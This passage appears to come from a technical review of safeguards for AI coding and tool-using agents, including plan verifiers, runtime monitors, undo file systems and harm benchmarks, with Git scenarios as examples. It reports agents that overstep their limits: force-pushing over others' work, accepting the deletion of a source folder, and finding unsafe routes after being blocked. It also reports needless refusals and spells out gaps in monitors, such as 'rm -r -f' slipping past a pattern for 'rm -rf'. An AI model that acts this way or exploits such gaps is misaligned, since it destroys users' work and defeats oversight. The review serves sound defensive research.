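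Planning can also raise the cost of a task. On the airline tasks, Opus cost $0.796 per task with Soteria and $0.318 without a safeguard, because Soteria writes a new plan at each turn of the conversation. On Toolathlon, where one plan is enough, Soteria reduced the cost from $0.972 to $0.431.

The Toolathlon results are less favourable than they appear in the table. Without a safeguard, Opus completed 13 of the 43 tasks (30.2 percent), five of them without a violation. With Soteria, it completed eight (18.6 percent), all without a violation. Soteria therefore increased the number of tasks completed without a violation by three but reduced the total number completed by five.

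Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how serious the violations are. Some Toolathlon rules forbid dangerous actions, such as deleting database tables. Others require good habits, such as listing a folder before writing a file and reading the file afterwards. In one run that broke these rules, Gemini 3 Flash fetched experiment results and wrote them to a file without checking what was already there. That could overwrite something important, or it could be harmless.

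### What the 100 percent figure measures

He and colleagues define conformance as the share of tasks with no violations, whether or not the agent completed them. Soteria reached 100 percent conformance with every model on every benchmark. To find out why, they tested it on the 50 airline tasks, adding its parts one at a time. The table shows the results for GPT-5.4-mini, in percent.

| Set-up | Completed | Completed without a violation | Conformance |
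|---|---|---|---|
| No plan, policy in the prompt | 48 | 34 | 64 |
| Unverified plan | 54 | 44 | 74 |
| Verified plan | 56 | 46 | 80 |
| Verified plan with sub-plans | 54 | 50 | 80 |
| Verified plan with sub-plans and monitor | 60 | 60 | 100 |

Having a plan helped more than verifying it. Verification raised violation-free completion by two percentage points, or one task out of 50. With Gemini 3 Flash, it did not change that rate, and conformance was still only 58 percent before the researchers added the monitor. Proving a plan correct did little to prevent violations when the model was free to depart from it.

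The monitor accounts for the jump to 100 percent. That result was almost guaranteed, because the monitor blocks calls that would break a rule and the researchers counted violations using the same rules. The figure confirms that the monitor works as designed, but it isn't independent evidence that the agent behaved safely.

The figure therefore depends on the quality of the rules. A language model drafted them from the policy documents and tool descriptions. The researchers then checked each policy clause by clause to make sure the rules covered every requirement on data changes that a monitor could enforce from the trace. This took a few hours per benchmark and produced 98 rules: 24 for the airline, 33 for retail and 41 for Toolathlon. While auditing the results, they also corrected some rules and added missing ones. This made the final rules more accurate, but it also means the researchers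 refined them on the same tasks they used for the test.

The published list still has gaps. For example, the airline pays $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one, but the formula accepts either amount, and a separate rule requires only that the flight be cancelled or delayed. An agent could therefore pay $100 per passenger for a delay without violating the rules.

One of Toolathlon's rules for Git, "commit before push", requires some earlier commit in the trace but doesn't specify a branch. Alice's agent could commit her edits to feature_2, switch to feature_1 and force-push an old commit over her colleagues' work without breaking the rule. The rule would also block a harmless push of a commit that Alice made herself yesterday, because that commit isn't in the agent's trace. Another rule forbids destructive deletion in the terminal by looking for four pieces of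 text, including `rm -rf`, so it misses the equivalent command `rm -r -f`, which contains none of them.

Soteria lacks other rules because the trace contains only tool calls. For example, τ²-bench's policies forbid an agent to write to the customer and call a tool in the same turn. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, found that Claude 3.7 did this in 97 to 99 percent of the conversations that the benchmark had marked as successful. Soteria has no rule against it, so a run in which they counted many violations could have none under Soteria's rules.

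### Whether the plan adds to the monitor

He and colleagues argue that a verified plan helps in two ways that a monitor alone can't. Dafny checks the whole sequence before the first call, and an agent whose call has been refused can look at the plan for another way to continue.

Blocking a call doesn't complete the task, so the agent also needs a way to recover. Dantas and colleagues describe a study in which a monitor blocked 94 percent of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly. Many of the agents found other unsafe routes after the monitor stopped them.

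Enforcing a rule about what must happen later requires checking the plan before it runs. A monitor can stop an agent from writing a file that it hasn't read, but it can't make the agent read the file back afterwards. It can only report the omission when the task ends. Soteria rejects a plan if any path through it lacks the second reading. However, only two of the 98 rules are of this kind, both from Toolathlon. Every airline and retail rule concerns a call's own arguments or the calls before it, so a monitor alone could enforce them all.

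This makes AgentSpec's results puzzling. It had a translation of the same rules, yet its conformance on the airline tasks ranged from 62 to 86 percent. An exact translation should have blocked every violation there, so AgentSpec's version probably omitted part of the rules. He and colleagues don't explain the gap. They also didn't test Soteria's own monitor without a plan, the most direct way to measure what the plan adds.

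The closest substitute is a comparison of Soteria with AgentSpec over five runs of the airline tasks, using GPT-5.4-mini and at most three planning retries. On average, Soteria completed 50.8 percent of tasks without a violation (95 percent confidence interval 46.3 to 55.3) and AgentSpec completed 48.0 percent (45.5 to 50.5), so the intervals overlap. Soteria's advantage was much larger with the two Claude models, but He and colleagues ran those only once.

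Xiao and colleagues provide evidence that a monitor can work well without a plan. Their system, ContrAgent, turns each rule into a small state machine that checks the agent's calls one by one. When it blocks a call, the message can include the step the agent missed. They tested it with Gemini 2.5 Flash on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks in seven fields, such as banking and healthcare. The tasks include both requests that the procedures allow and requests that they forbid.

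| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None, and no procedures in the prompt | 91% | 32% |
| Procedures in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| A second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent's monitor | 90% | 98% |

The monitor blocked almost every forbidden task and rarely kept the agent from completing a permitted one. Putting the procedures in the prompt made the agent refuse too many permitted tasks, and this got worse as the number of rules grew. When ten or more rules applied, the agent with the procedures in its prompt completed only 18 percent of permitted tasks, while the agent with the monitor completed at least 77 percent regardless of the number of rules.

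A monitor's message is most useful when the agent can still make the call it missed. In the airline example, the agent can check for flown flights after a refused cancellation and then try again. In Alice's toy model, the message can come too late. If her agent commits to feature_1 without pulling, the branch diverges and the agent can neither pull nor push. A monitor that enforces preconditions allows every step up to and including the commit, and blocks only the push. A verifier that checked the whole plan would have found that the push was impossible before the agent changed her files.

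## Running the plan: confirmation, interruption and undo

In Git-Assistant, a module called the Executor runs a plan once it has passed every check. Other people can still change the repository at any moment, including while the plan runs.

### Git-Assistant's Executor

Garrachón Ruiz and colleagues use fixed code, not the language model, to turn each planned action into a Git command. The code replaces placeholders with the real names the model returned with the goal. The same action always becomes the same command, which rules out invented options such as "-noedit".

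The Executor shows the user the commands and asks for confirmation once. It then runs them in order, which took 10.5 seconds on average in the tests. It also generates a message for each commit from the differences between the last commit and the current files. If a step needs a person's judgment, such as resolving a merge conflict, the Executor hands control to the user and then continues with the remaining commands.

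In Alice's plan, `git stash pop` could cause a conflict if a colleague has edited the same lines. Git then writes both versions into the file and keeps the stash entry. According to Git's manual, users should resolve the conflict by hand and then delete the entry. If the Executor carried on without her, `git add -u` would select the file with both versions still in it, and the next two commands would publish it.

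No one was available to answer questions during the automated tests, so Garrachón Ruiz and colleagues switched off the hand-over and settled every conflict in favour of the newest commit. In real use, that rule would discard one side's edits without asking anyone.

### What Alice can judge from eight commands

Alice can check that the list names the right branch, that it ends in an ordinary push, not a forced one, and that `git stash` has a matching `git stash pop`. But she can't tell from the list what the commands will do to her files. `git add -u` selects every modified file that Git tracks, including one where she typed a password for testing. `git stash pop` looks the same whether or not it will cause a conflict.

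Coding agents that ask for approval have the same problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In 31 of them, an uninformative approval prompt contributed to the misuse. For example, approving `python3 setup.py` permits whatever the script contains. In 80 reports, users had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts. The reports cover only failures, so they don't show how often approval works.

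A dry run can show some of a command's effects. `git push --dry-run` does everything except send the commits, according to Git's manual. But a dry run only covers the next command in the present state. Before the plan starts, Alice's commit doesn't exist, so a dry run of the push can't include it. The assistant could instead run the first seven commands in a disposable copy of the repository and show her the resulting commit. It could also run them in the real repository and ask her again just before the push, when she can see exactly what she is about to publish.

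### A colleague pushes first

Suppose a colleague, Ben, pushes a commit to feature_1 just after Alice's `git pull`. The next three commands still work because they restore, select and commit her edits on her own computer. Then `git push` fails because Git normally updates a branch on the server only if the new version contains every commit already there, and Alice's version lacks Ben's commit.

No work is lost. Alice is on feature_1 with clean files and an empty stash, and her edits are in a local commit. The server has Ben's commit, so the two copies of the branch have diverged. The plan was valid for the state the Observer had read, but the state has changed since then.

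| Response to the failed push | Result |
|---|---|
| Run the same push again | Git rejects it again |
| Force the push | The push succeeds and removes Ben's commit from the branch |
| Make a new plan without fetching | The new plan has the same push, which Git rejects |
| Fetch, then make a new plan | The new plan combines the two commits and pushes the result |

Retrying makes sense after a passing fault, such as a dropped connection, but it won't help here because Ben's commit will still be on the server. Replanning works only if the system fetches first. A rejected push doesn't update Alice's local record of the server, so feature_1 still looks one commit ahead, and a planner given that state will choose an ordinary push. Git-Assistant's plans can include a fetch, but by the time the fetch runs, the planner has already decided whether to pull.

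Git-Assistant's pull action for diverged branches becomes available after a fetch. GitHub's *Dealing with non-fast-forward errors* also recommends fetching, merging and pushing again.

The goal may need to change as well. Alice asked to add her modified files, but those changes are already in the local commit. If the language model translated her original request again, the resulting goal could require a second commit with no changes left to include. The remaining goal is for feature_1 and its remote copy to match and include both people's work. Alice should also confirm the new plan, since it contains a merge she hasn't approved. Garrachón Ruiz and colleagues describe handing conflicts to the user, but not replanning after a rejected push.

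A forced push needs its own protection against outdated information, because it skips the check that saved Ben's commit. Git offers a safer version, `--force-with-lease`, which replaces the branch only if the server's copy is still at an expected commit. This suits Alice when she has squashed her own published commits. The Executor could supply the commit identifier that the Observer recorded when it read the repository, so the push would fail if anyone had pushed since. If the command doesn't name a commit, Git uses Alice's local record of the server. According to Git's manual, this check is easy to defeat, because some editors fetch in the background and update the record before she has seen the new commits.

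### Wrong models and half-finished plans

A command can also fail because it behaves differently from its description in the action model. Many teams install hooks, which are programs that Git runs before it accepts a commit or push. If a hook on the server refuses all pushes to feature_1, fetching and replanning won't help. The repository looks unchanged and no fact in the model represents the hook, so the planner will return the same push every time. The system has to detect the repetition and stop, or someone has to add the missing precondition.

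The process can also stop halfway. If Alice's laptop loses power just after `git stash`, her files will look as if she had never edited them. The Observer doesn't collect the contents of the stash, so a restarted Git-Assistant would detect no modified files and might act as if there were nothing to commit. A log of completed steps would prevent this.

Even a log may not show how far an interrupted step got. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that records an agent's actions as a single transaction, a group of changes that take effect together or not at all. After a crash, the system can automatically cancel a transaction that hadn't started executing. If the log shows that some commands ran, it flags the transaction for manual review, because it can't prove how far they got. An interrupted push is easy to resolve, since a fetch shows whether the commit arrived and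 pushing it again does no harm. An interrupted email is harder, because resending it may deliver it twice.

### NaSh, a proposal for a shell with undo

When a command has done damage, replanning from the new state may not help, because the planner can't restore a deleted file that nobody copied. Among the incidents in Zhong and colleagues' study for which they could tell how repairable the harm was, 40 percent involved permanent loss or disclosure, 29 percent took substantial effort to repair and 31 percent were easy to repair.

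*NaSh* (Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a command shell that accepts requests in English and lets users reverse what it does. The language model writes a script instead of acting directly, so the user can inspect the script and rerun it without relying on the model to give the same answer twice. The script runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what it can affect.

Before changing the real files, the sandbox saves their old versions in a layer that belongs to that command. Gyawali and colleagues call this an inverse overlay. Ordinary overlays, which container systems such as Docker use, keep the new versions separate from the real files until the user accepts the changes. With an inverse overlay, other programs can use the new files immediately, and the user can still undo the command much later. Accepting the changes permanently means deleting the saved versions.

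NaSh would also summarise which files each command added, changed or deleted. This is useful because requests in English are often vague. For example, "Delete all log files in the /logs directory" doesn't specify whether to include hidden files or subfolders, but the user could see from the summary which files the script had deleted and restore them.

Undoing a command late can cause problems because other work may depend on the change. If Alice undoes one command after a later one has edited the same file, NaSh could detect the conflict by comparing version numbers. The conflict would be harder to detect if she undid the installation of a software package that a later package needed, because the two installations may not touch the same files.

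The sandbox would block network access unless the user allowed it for a particular command. Alice would have to allow fetch, pull and push, and NaSh couldn't undo the push. Gyawali and colleagues discuss finer controls for calls to outside services, such as grouping several calls into one prompt, but leave them as open problems. NaSh is a design they planned to develop, and the paper reports no finished implementation or tests.

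### YoloFS, a file system with undo

Undo is still uncommon in research on agents. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of memory and stored state, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. One system with detailed measurements is YoloFS, which Zhong and colleagues built for Linux. Unlike NaSh, it keeps the agent's changes away from the real files until the user accepts them:

1. When a command changes a file, YoloFS puts the new version in a separate store and directs the agent to it. The real file stays the same.
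2. After each command, it marks the point in a journal and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted.
3. If the agent sees a mistake, it can return to an earlier mark, and YoloFS rebuilds the state from the journal.
4. At the end, the user reviews the overall changes and accepts or discards them. The agent can't accept its own changes.

YoloFS can also ask the user before a command opens a sensitive file, such as a private key, because undo can't protect a secret after an agent has read it.

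Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a code formatter that deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6 let the damage happen in ten tasks and prompted the user first in one. With YoloFS, it detected and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three it accepted the changes, including a deployment script's deletion of the source folder, which it treated as normal.

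The real files were safe in all 11 tasks, because nobody had accepted the changes. But no people reviewed the changes, so the test doesn't show that users would have rejected the three sets that Claude accepted. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, which makes a missing file easier to notice than in a large project.

YoloFS also reduced user interruptions. On 112 routine file tasks with Claude Code, the average fell from 0.9 to 0.4 per task, and the success rate was 99 percent with YoloFS and 98 percent without it. In a test that involved editing and rebuilding the Linux kernel, YoloFS was as fast as an ordinary file system until the end, when it took 3.5 seconds to apply changes to more than 100,000 files. *Planarian* (2026) reports similarly low overhead for another system, which takes a snapshot after every tool call. This added 1 percent to the running time of nine system-administration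 tasks, compared with 20 percent for full snapshots.

For Git, the snapshot has to include the `.git` folder, where Git keeps commits and branches. YoloFS covers the whole file system, so it could reverse even a hard reset. Cordon leaves `.git` out of its sandbox snapshots to save time.

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a recovery system that returns an agent's conversation and files to the same earlier point. It also adds a summary of the failed attempt to help the agent avoid repeating it. On 82 long engineering tasks, this worked better with both models tested than continuing from the damaged state or restarting with notes.

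### Effects that leave the computer

Restoring a local snapshot cannot undo a push. Once Alice's commit is on the server, Ben may have pulled it and built on it. She can run `git revert`, which adds a new commit that reverses the old one, but both stay in the history. This is called a compensating action because it makes up for an earlier action without erasing it.

Databases have used the idea since 1987 in sagas, which split a long job into small transactions and give each one a compensating operation to undo it. *SagaLLM* (2025) applies sagas to language-model agents, using recorded inputs and outputs to work out what to reverse and a dependency graph to order the steps. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises SagaLLM for relying on the model to find each compensating call and its inputs, since a wrong guess could do further damage. For Git, a person could write down each command's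 compensating operation once, in the same file as the preconditions and effects.

Sending an email cannot be fully undone, so *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) treats tool calls differently depending on whether they can be reversed. In the paper's example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car and then emails a confirmation. Atomix makes the bookings at once because it can cancel them, though perhaps for a fee. It holds the email until every booking has succeeded. If the flight fails, it cancels the other bookings and deletes the unsent message.

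The test used 500 emails that the system should not have sent, with 100 for each of five reasons to abandon a task, such as a failed tool or outdated information.

| Method | Wrongly sent emails, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No transaction | 500 |
| Compensation afterwards | 400 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and running again | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix, with email wrongly labelled as reversible | 300 |

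All the methods delivered the 500 valid emails. The percentages are a poor guide to real use, because whether each method succeeded depended mostly on the reason for stopping. Compensation let emails out for four of the five reasons, 400 in total. The last row is a reason to be cautious about the labels, which people have to write for each tool, much as they write an action model.

Atomix stood out less in recovering from faults. When the researchers made 30 percent of tool calls fail in simulated retail tasks, Atomix completed 17 of 30 tasks cleanly, and restoring a checkpoint completed 16. The other methods completed almost none.

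Under the same rule, the assistant would wait to push until Alice's local commit was ready and the assistant had fetched again. This would make a rejected push less likely, though Ben could still push between the fetch and Alice's push.

Holding calls back can't guarantee that two irreversible actions happen together. If an agent must send a payment and an email, the payment may go through before the email fails. Atomix can only retry, stop and report which action went through. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that avoiding this requires the services to cooperate. Gyawali and colleagues suggest that services provide an undo operation for each call and include its conditions, such as a deadline, in the response. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions is a simple version of this.

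## What simulated tests show about errors and unsafe actions

Researchers can compare these designs by letting an assistant run its commands in a simulated environment, which is a disposable copy or imitation of a real system, and then inspecting the result. Suppose Alice's assistant tries to put her edits on the latest version of the branch feature_1, and Ben has just pushed a commit to that branch. The attempt could end in several ways.

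| What the assistant does | Does a command fail? | Are her edits on the server's feature_1? | Is Ben's commit gone from the branch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries to switch branches over her edits, gets an error and stops | Yes | No | No |
| Commits and pushes her edits to feature_2 | No | No | No |
| Commits to feature_1 without pulling, then forces the push | No | Yes | Yes |
| Runs all eight commands | No | Yes | No |
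| Gets an error from an ordinary push, then forces it | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first four rows show the basic outcomes: a command fails, the commands run but give the wrong result, the commands run and do harm, or the assistant does the task as intended. The last row shows that one run can combine an error, a finished task and harm, so a test has to check for each separately. An error rate covers only the first question in the table.

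### How the Git-Assistant test worked

Garrachón Ruiz and colleagues found no existing benchmark that suited their assistant, so they built two test sets. For the first, they made a pair of local and remote repositories by hand. The main branch is level with the server. Of three other branches, one is behind it, one is ahead and one has diverged. Another branch exists only on the server, and another only on the user's machine. The user's folder also contains untracked files and uncommitted edits, and the edits stop Git from switching directly to three of the branches.

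For the second set, a program generates repositories by simulating a team's work. Over 20 to 30 rounds, it switches at random between the user's copy and the colleagues' copies and performs Git operations with fixed probabilities, such as 80 percent for a commit and 10 percent for a rebase. This leaves some branches outdated or diverged. The requests for these repositories are harder, and many combine several operations.

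Each set has 100 requests, made from 25 tasks worded four ways. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and the researchers checked them by hand. For each task, the researchers wrote a correct command sequence and ran it to produce a reference state.

After each run, a program used file hashes to compare the repository with the reference state. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, so two files with the same hash are almost certainly identical. The program checked the files on local and remote branches, the files in the user's folder, and the tags. Any series of commands that led to the reference state counted as correct.

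### Results with GPT-4o

GPT-4o wrote the commands by itself in two of the three conditions, one without information about the repository and one with a description of its state. In the third condition, the hybrid, it wrote only the goal and a planner found the commands. The times cover reading the repository and producing the commands, but not running them.

| Repositories and method | Correct final state | Tasks with an error | Average time |
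|---|---|---|---|
| Handcrafted, model alone | 12% | 97% | 3.9 s |
| Handcrafted, model with repository state | 19% | 78% | 16.2 s |
| Handcrafted, hybrid | 81% | 3% | 31.3 s |
| Random, model alone | 12% | 89% | 5.5 s |
| Random, model with repository state | 16% | 76% | 20.2 s |
| Random, hybrid | 59% | 10% | 38.4 s |

The hybrid beat the better of the two LLM-only methods by 62 percentage points on the handcrafted repositories and 43 on the random ones. Describing the repository to the model helped little. In the random repositories, doing so meant the share of tasks in which the remote branches ended up correct fell from 57 to 53 percent.

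Some tasks are counted in both the accuracy and error columns. On the handcrafted repositories, the model alone reached the correct state in 12 tasks but finished only three without an error, so at least nine of its correct results came with an error. In some of these tasks, the failed command may have been unnecessary. The comparison may also have been too lenient. Squashing several commits into one changes the history but not the latest version of any file. If the program compared only those latest versions, it would count a failed squash as correct.

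### Fewer errors, more silent mistakes

These figures also set limits on how often each method produced a wrong result without an error. In the random repositories, the hybrid ended 41 tasks in the wrong state, and at most ten of those had an error. So in at least 31 tasks, every command succeeded but the result was wrong. The model with the repository state had only 24 tasks without an error, so this can have happened in at most 24 of its tasks.

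The planner therefore increased silent mistakes, although it also more than tripled the number of correct results. When a language model alone misreads a request and omits the stash command, Git's error message may alert the user, but the hybrid's plan for a misread request runs without an error.

The results with o4-mini are more extreme.

| Repositories and method | Correct final state | Tasks with an error |
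|---|---|---|
| Handcrafted, model alone | 19% | 91% |
| Handcrafted, model with repository state | 24% | 65% |
| Handcrafted, hybrid | 34% | 1% |
| Random, model alone | 9% | 88% |
| Random, model with repository state | 26% | 50% |
| Random, hybrid | 42% | 17% |

On the handcrafted repositories, the hybrid had an error in one task but reached the correct state in only 34, so it made at least 65 silent mistakes. Many of these involved the files in the user's folder. The remote branches were correct in 76 tasks and the local branches in 71, but those files were correct in only 46. According to Garrachón Ruiz and colleagues, o4-mini took liberties in how it left them, especially when a plan used the stash.

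Without the goal that keeps Alice's edits in her files, the planner could leave those edits in the stash. She could easily get them back, so this would be a wrong result rather than serious harm.

Garrachón Ruiz and colleagues suggest that o4-mini is better at working out steps, which the LLM-only methods need, while GPT-4o is better at understanding what a user means, which the hybrid needs. This explanation fits the results, since o4-mini improved most of the LLM-only scores and lowered both hybrid scores. But two models are too few to establish a general rule, and a prompt that suited GPT-4o may have suited o4-mini less well.

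*GitGoodBench* (Lindenbauer, Bogomolov and Zharov, 2025), an earlier Git benchmark, found a similar gap between running without errors and getting the task right. GPT-4o had special tools for resolving merge conflicts, tidying a series of commits and dividing a large set of changes into sensible commits. It finished 88 percent of the tasks without an error but solved only 21 percent. In the two kinds of task that involve arranging commits, a task counted as solved only if a language model judge preferred GPT-4o's version to the human developers' version twice, with the order of the two reversed the second time. An unsolved task could therefore still have an acceptable result.

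### How much the comparison proves

Most of the errors in both LLM-only conditions were harmless refusals by Git, so the 97 percent error rate does not measure danger. One of the paper's research questions was how well the assistant keeps users out of problematic states, but Garrachón Ruiz and colleagues did not measure a rate of unsafe actions for any method. The test would record a wrong final state whether an assistant removed Ben's commit with a forced push or left Alice's edits in the stash.

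The test would miss some harm because it ignores intermediate states and the contents of the stash. An assistant could push a file containing a password, then delete the file in the next commit. The final files would match the reference, but anyone with access to the server could still find the password in the history. An assistant could also delete an old stash entry that held a week of Alice's work.

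One disadvantage of the LLM-only methods was that they wrote all their commands in advance, so they could not read an error and try again, as coding agents normally do. When Git blocks a checkout, its error message includes instructions to commit or stash the changes first, which most agents could follow. About 90 percent of GPT-4o's errors when it was given the repository state were failed checkouts, so a single retry might have fixed many of them.

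A better prompt might have helped as well. The published prompt template for these methods includes a reminder to consider pulling before a push, but none about stashing before a checkout. Unlike CGAP's tests, the experiment has no condition with the planner's rules in the prompt, so it can't separate the benefit of searching for a plan from the benefit of knowing Git's rules.

The sample is also smaller than it looks because the four wordings of each task are not independent tests. If the 100 requests in the random repositories were independent, the hybrid's 59 percent would have a margin of error of about 10 points. If all four wordings of a task always succeeded or failed together, the margin would be about 19 points. The actual margin is somewhere between these figures, and the hybrid's 43-point lead is too large for sampling error to explain in either case. Small differences, such as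 12 percent against 16, could be due to chance.

The best models now plan far better than GPT-4o or o4-mini. Nobody has published the same test with a 2026 model, so the size of the hybrid's lead today is unknown.

Two of the paper's figures also don't match its main results. A table of accuracy by type of operation lists the hybrid at 100 percent for commits, merges and squashes. If the table's percentages are converted into numbers of requests, they add up to 3 successes for the model alone, 22 for the model with the repository state and 97 for the hybrid. Those are exactly the numbers of tasks that ran without an error, while the numbers that ended in the correct state were 12, 19 and 81. The table therefore probably shows how often each operation ran without an error, and it doesn't show which operations ran without an error but produced the wrong result.

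The other discrepancy is in the results for the random repositories. According to the text, the hybrid led by at least 30 points in getting the remote branches right. In the results table, the hybrid scored 81 percent and the other two scored 57 and 53 percent, so its leads were 24 and 28 points, which is still a wide margin.

### Why better planning need not be safer

In *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 language models on robot tasks, without a planner, and measured danger separately from planning ability. In one example, a robot has to put down a knife while a child is near the table. Leaving the knife on the table or shutting it in a drawer would achieve the goal, but only the drawer keeps it away from the child.

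The model receives a PDDL description of the actions, the goal and the situation, including that a child is near the table. A hidden version of the problem adds a danger counter, which goes up if the robot puts the knife on the table while the child is there. A program then runs the model's plan and classifies it as invalid, valid but dangerous, or valid and safe. The table shows percentage results for six of the models on 1,044 hard tasks.

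| Model | Invalid plan | Valid but dangerous | Valid and safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 0.5 | 18.5 | 81.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.4 | 28.3 | 71.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, with reasoning | 0.7 | 43.0 | 56.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.0 | 48.2 | 44.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 47.5 | 30.9 | 21.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 99.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

Gemini 3 Pro almost always produced a valid plan, but more than a quarter of its plans were dangerous. (The paper also gives this figure as 28.7 percent, which seems to include the invalid plans.) Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, produced the fewest dangerous plans because its plans almost never worked. Claude Sonnet 4.5 planned much better than Llama 3.1 405B and produced more safe plans, but also more dangerous ones.

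To measure caution separately from competence, Zhang and colleagues also ran each plan as if every precondition held and checked whether it triggered a danger. They call the percentage of plans that triggered no danger the model's "safety intention". Among 18 open models, the share of valid plans ranged from 0.4 to 99.3 percent, but safety intention only from 38 to 57 percent. Only GPT-5 and two Gemini models had safety intention scores above 70 percent.

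Let *F* be the share of tasks with a valid plan, *S* the share with a plan that is both valid and safe, and *SI* the safety intention. Across all 23 models, *S* was very close to *F* × *SI*, so the share of tasks with a valid but dangerous plan, *F* − *S*, was roughly *F* × (1 − *SI*).

Suppose a model's safety intention, the share of its valid plans that are safe, stays at 50 percent while its share of valid plans rises from 20 to 100 percent. Its safe plans and its dangerous plans would each rise from 10 to 50 percent of tasks. Better planning alone makes a model both more useful and more dangerous, because a plan has to work before it can do good or harm.

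A planner also raises the share of valid plans, but whether it avoids a danger depends on the action model. In a typical task in this study, the safe plan needs one more action than the dangerous one, so a planner that searched for the shortest plan using the same files as the language models would usually choose the dangerous plan. It would choose a safe plan if its files included the danger counter and its goal required the counter to stay at zero. The forbidden fact in Alice's toy model, which marks a branch as overwritten, works the same way.

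Zhang and colleagues did not test any system that combines a language model with a planner, and they note that such systems may differ in safety. The rates they report are also higher than everyday rates would be, because they narrowed 12,279 tasks to 1,044 that were hard for a panel of seven models. Some of the dangers are matters of judgment, such as whether a delivery robot should interrupt a church service.

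Giving the models irrelevant actions to choose from made their plans less safe. When the researchers added up to 64 such actions to 50 of the tasks, GPT-5 mini still produced valid plans almost every time, but its share of safe plans fell by 22.9 percentage points. This could matter for an office agent with hundreds of tools.

### Coding agents that finish the task and do harm

Similar results appear in tests with real files and commands. *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models as coding agents on 716 tasks in simulated software projects. DeepSeek-V3 failed or needlessly refused in 26.1 percent of its runs, and the newer DeepSeek-V3.2 in 13.8 percent. But the share of all runs with a safety violation rose from about 54 percent for DeepSeek-V3 to about 69 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2.

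Claude Opus 4.6, one of the strongest models tested, had the lowest rate of violations, so more capable models were not always worse. It still committed violations in 60 percent of the runs with a harmless request and no planted malicious instructions, excluding runs in which it failed or needlessly refused. Hu and colleagues count any command that matches a dangerous pattern as a violation, and they use a language model to find violations that the patterns miss, so a violation does not always mean actual damage.

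*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses two programs to check the final state of each task, one for whether the agent did the task and one for a particular kind of harm. In one task, the agent has to write a script that appends one file to another and renumbers the lines. Running the script again must not append the same text twice. An agent can meet this requirement by emptying the source file after copying it, which passes the task test but destroys a file the user wanted to keep.

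Four strong models from 2026 completed an average of 95.1 percent of the 150 tasks. They caused harm in 58.2 percent of the tasks and completed only 37.0 percent without it. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest completion rate, at 98.7 percent, but the lowest rate of safe completion, at 26.7 percent.

These rates don't describe ordinary use, because Chen and colleagues repeatedly reworded ordinary tasks until a weaker agent completed them harmfully, and then kept 150 of the results. Human reviewers checked 25 of the final tasks and judged four invalid, for example because the harm test was wrong or the user might have expected the outcome. The results still show that a completion rate is a poor measure of harm. The method doesn't require knowing how the agent chose its commands, so researchers could also use it to test a planner.

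### What a fair comparison would measure

A fair test of methods for carrying out software commands would give every method the same repositories, requests and language model, and would use stronger baselines than the Git-Assistant experiment did. Comparing four conditions would show where any improvement comes from.

| Condition | What it would show |
|---|---|
| An agent that reads errors and tries again | What the model can do in normal use |
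| The same agent with the action model's rules in its prompt | How much knowing the rules helps |
| The same agent with a monitor that enforces those rules | How much enforcement adds |
| A language model that writes the goal and a planner that finds the steps | How much searching for a plan adds |

Comparisons between tests also need to keep the software that runs the agent the same where possible, because it can matter more than the model. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents took actions that a harmless request had not authorised, such as deleting a backup of passwords while tidying a folder. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 1.1 to 27.7 percent of runs, depending on the agent product it ran in. The rate was lowest in OpenHands, which asks before continuing.

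**Separate tests for the task and for harm.** For Alice's request, the task test would check that her edits are on the server's copy of feature_1. Several other programs would check for harm:

- Every commit that was on a server branch before the run is still there.
- No untracked file has reached the server in any commit, including one that a later commit removed.
- Every edit Alice had made still exists in her files, in the stash or in a commit.
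- The branches that she didn't mention are unchanged.

These checks accept different correct solutions because they don't require one exact final state. They also cover the stash and the history, which the Git-Assistant test didn't. Errors, time and requests for help would go into separate columns, because otherwise a method could look safe just by failing or refusing most of the time. Hu and colleagues deal with this by counting a refusal as safe only when the task couldn't be done safely.

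Different people should write the harm tests and the action model. If both use the same list of dangers, the planner will avoid those dangers almost by definition, much as Soteria's monitor had no violations of the rules it enforced. The tests are informative when they cover dangers that the action model's writers did not think of.

**Real commands and vague requests.** Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, have already built much of what such a test needs. Their 69 tasks include eight on repositories and working folders, such as deleting stale branches, dropping an old stash entry and resetting a branch. The agent uses the real Git program. A script records the state before and after each run, then checks separately whether the agent took the intended action, changed the wrong object or did more than necessary.

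The repository stays the same while the request changes. For instance, one version names the exact branch to delete, and another mentions only "the old one", which fits several branches. Across five combinations of agent and model, the agents changed the wrong thing or went too far in 55.8 to 67.8 percent of the runs in which they acted. Vague references to the target caused most of the wrong-target mistakes. A planner alone would not prevent these mistakes, because the language model would still choose the branch.

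A test can also make an agent look more careful than it is if the requests state what the agent is allowed to do, because real users seldom include such statements. In paired scenarios run by Qu and colleagues, Claude Code never overstepped when the request included this statement, but did so in 17.1 percent of scenarios without it.

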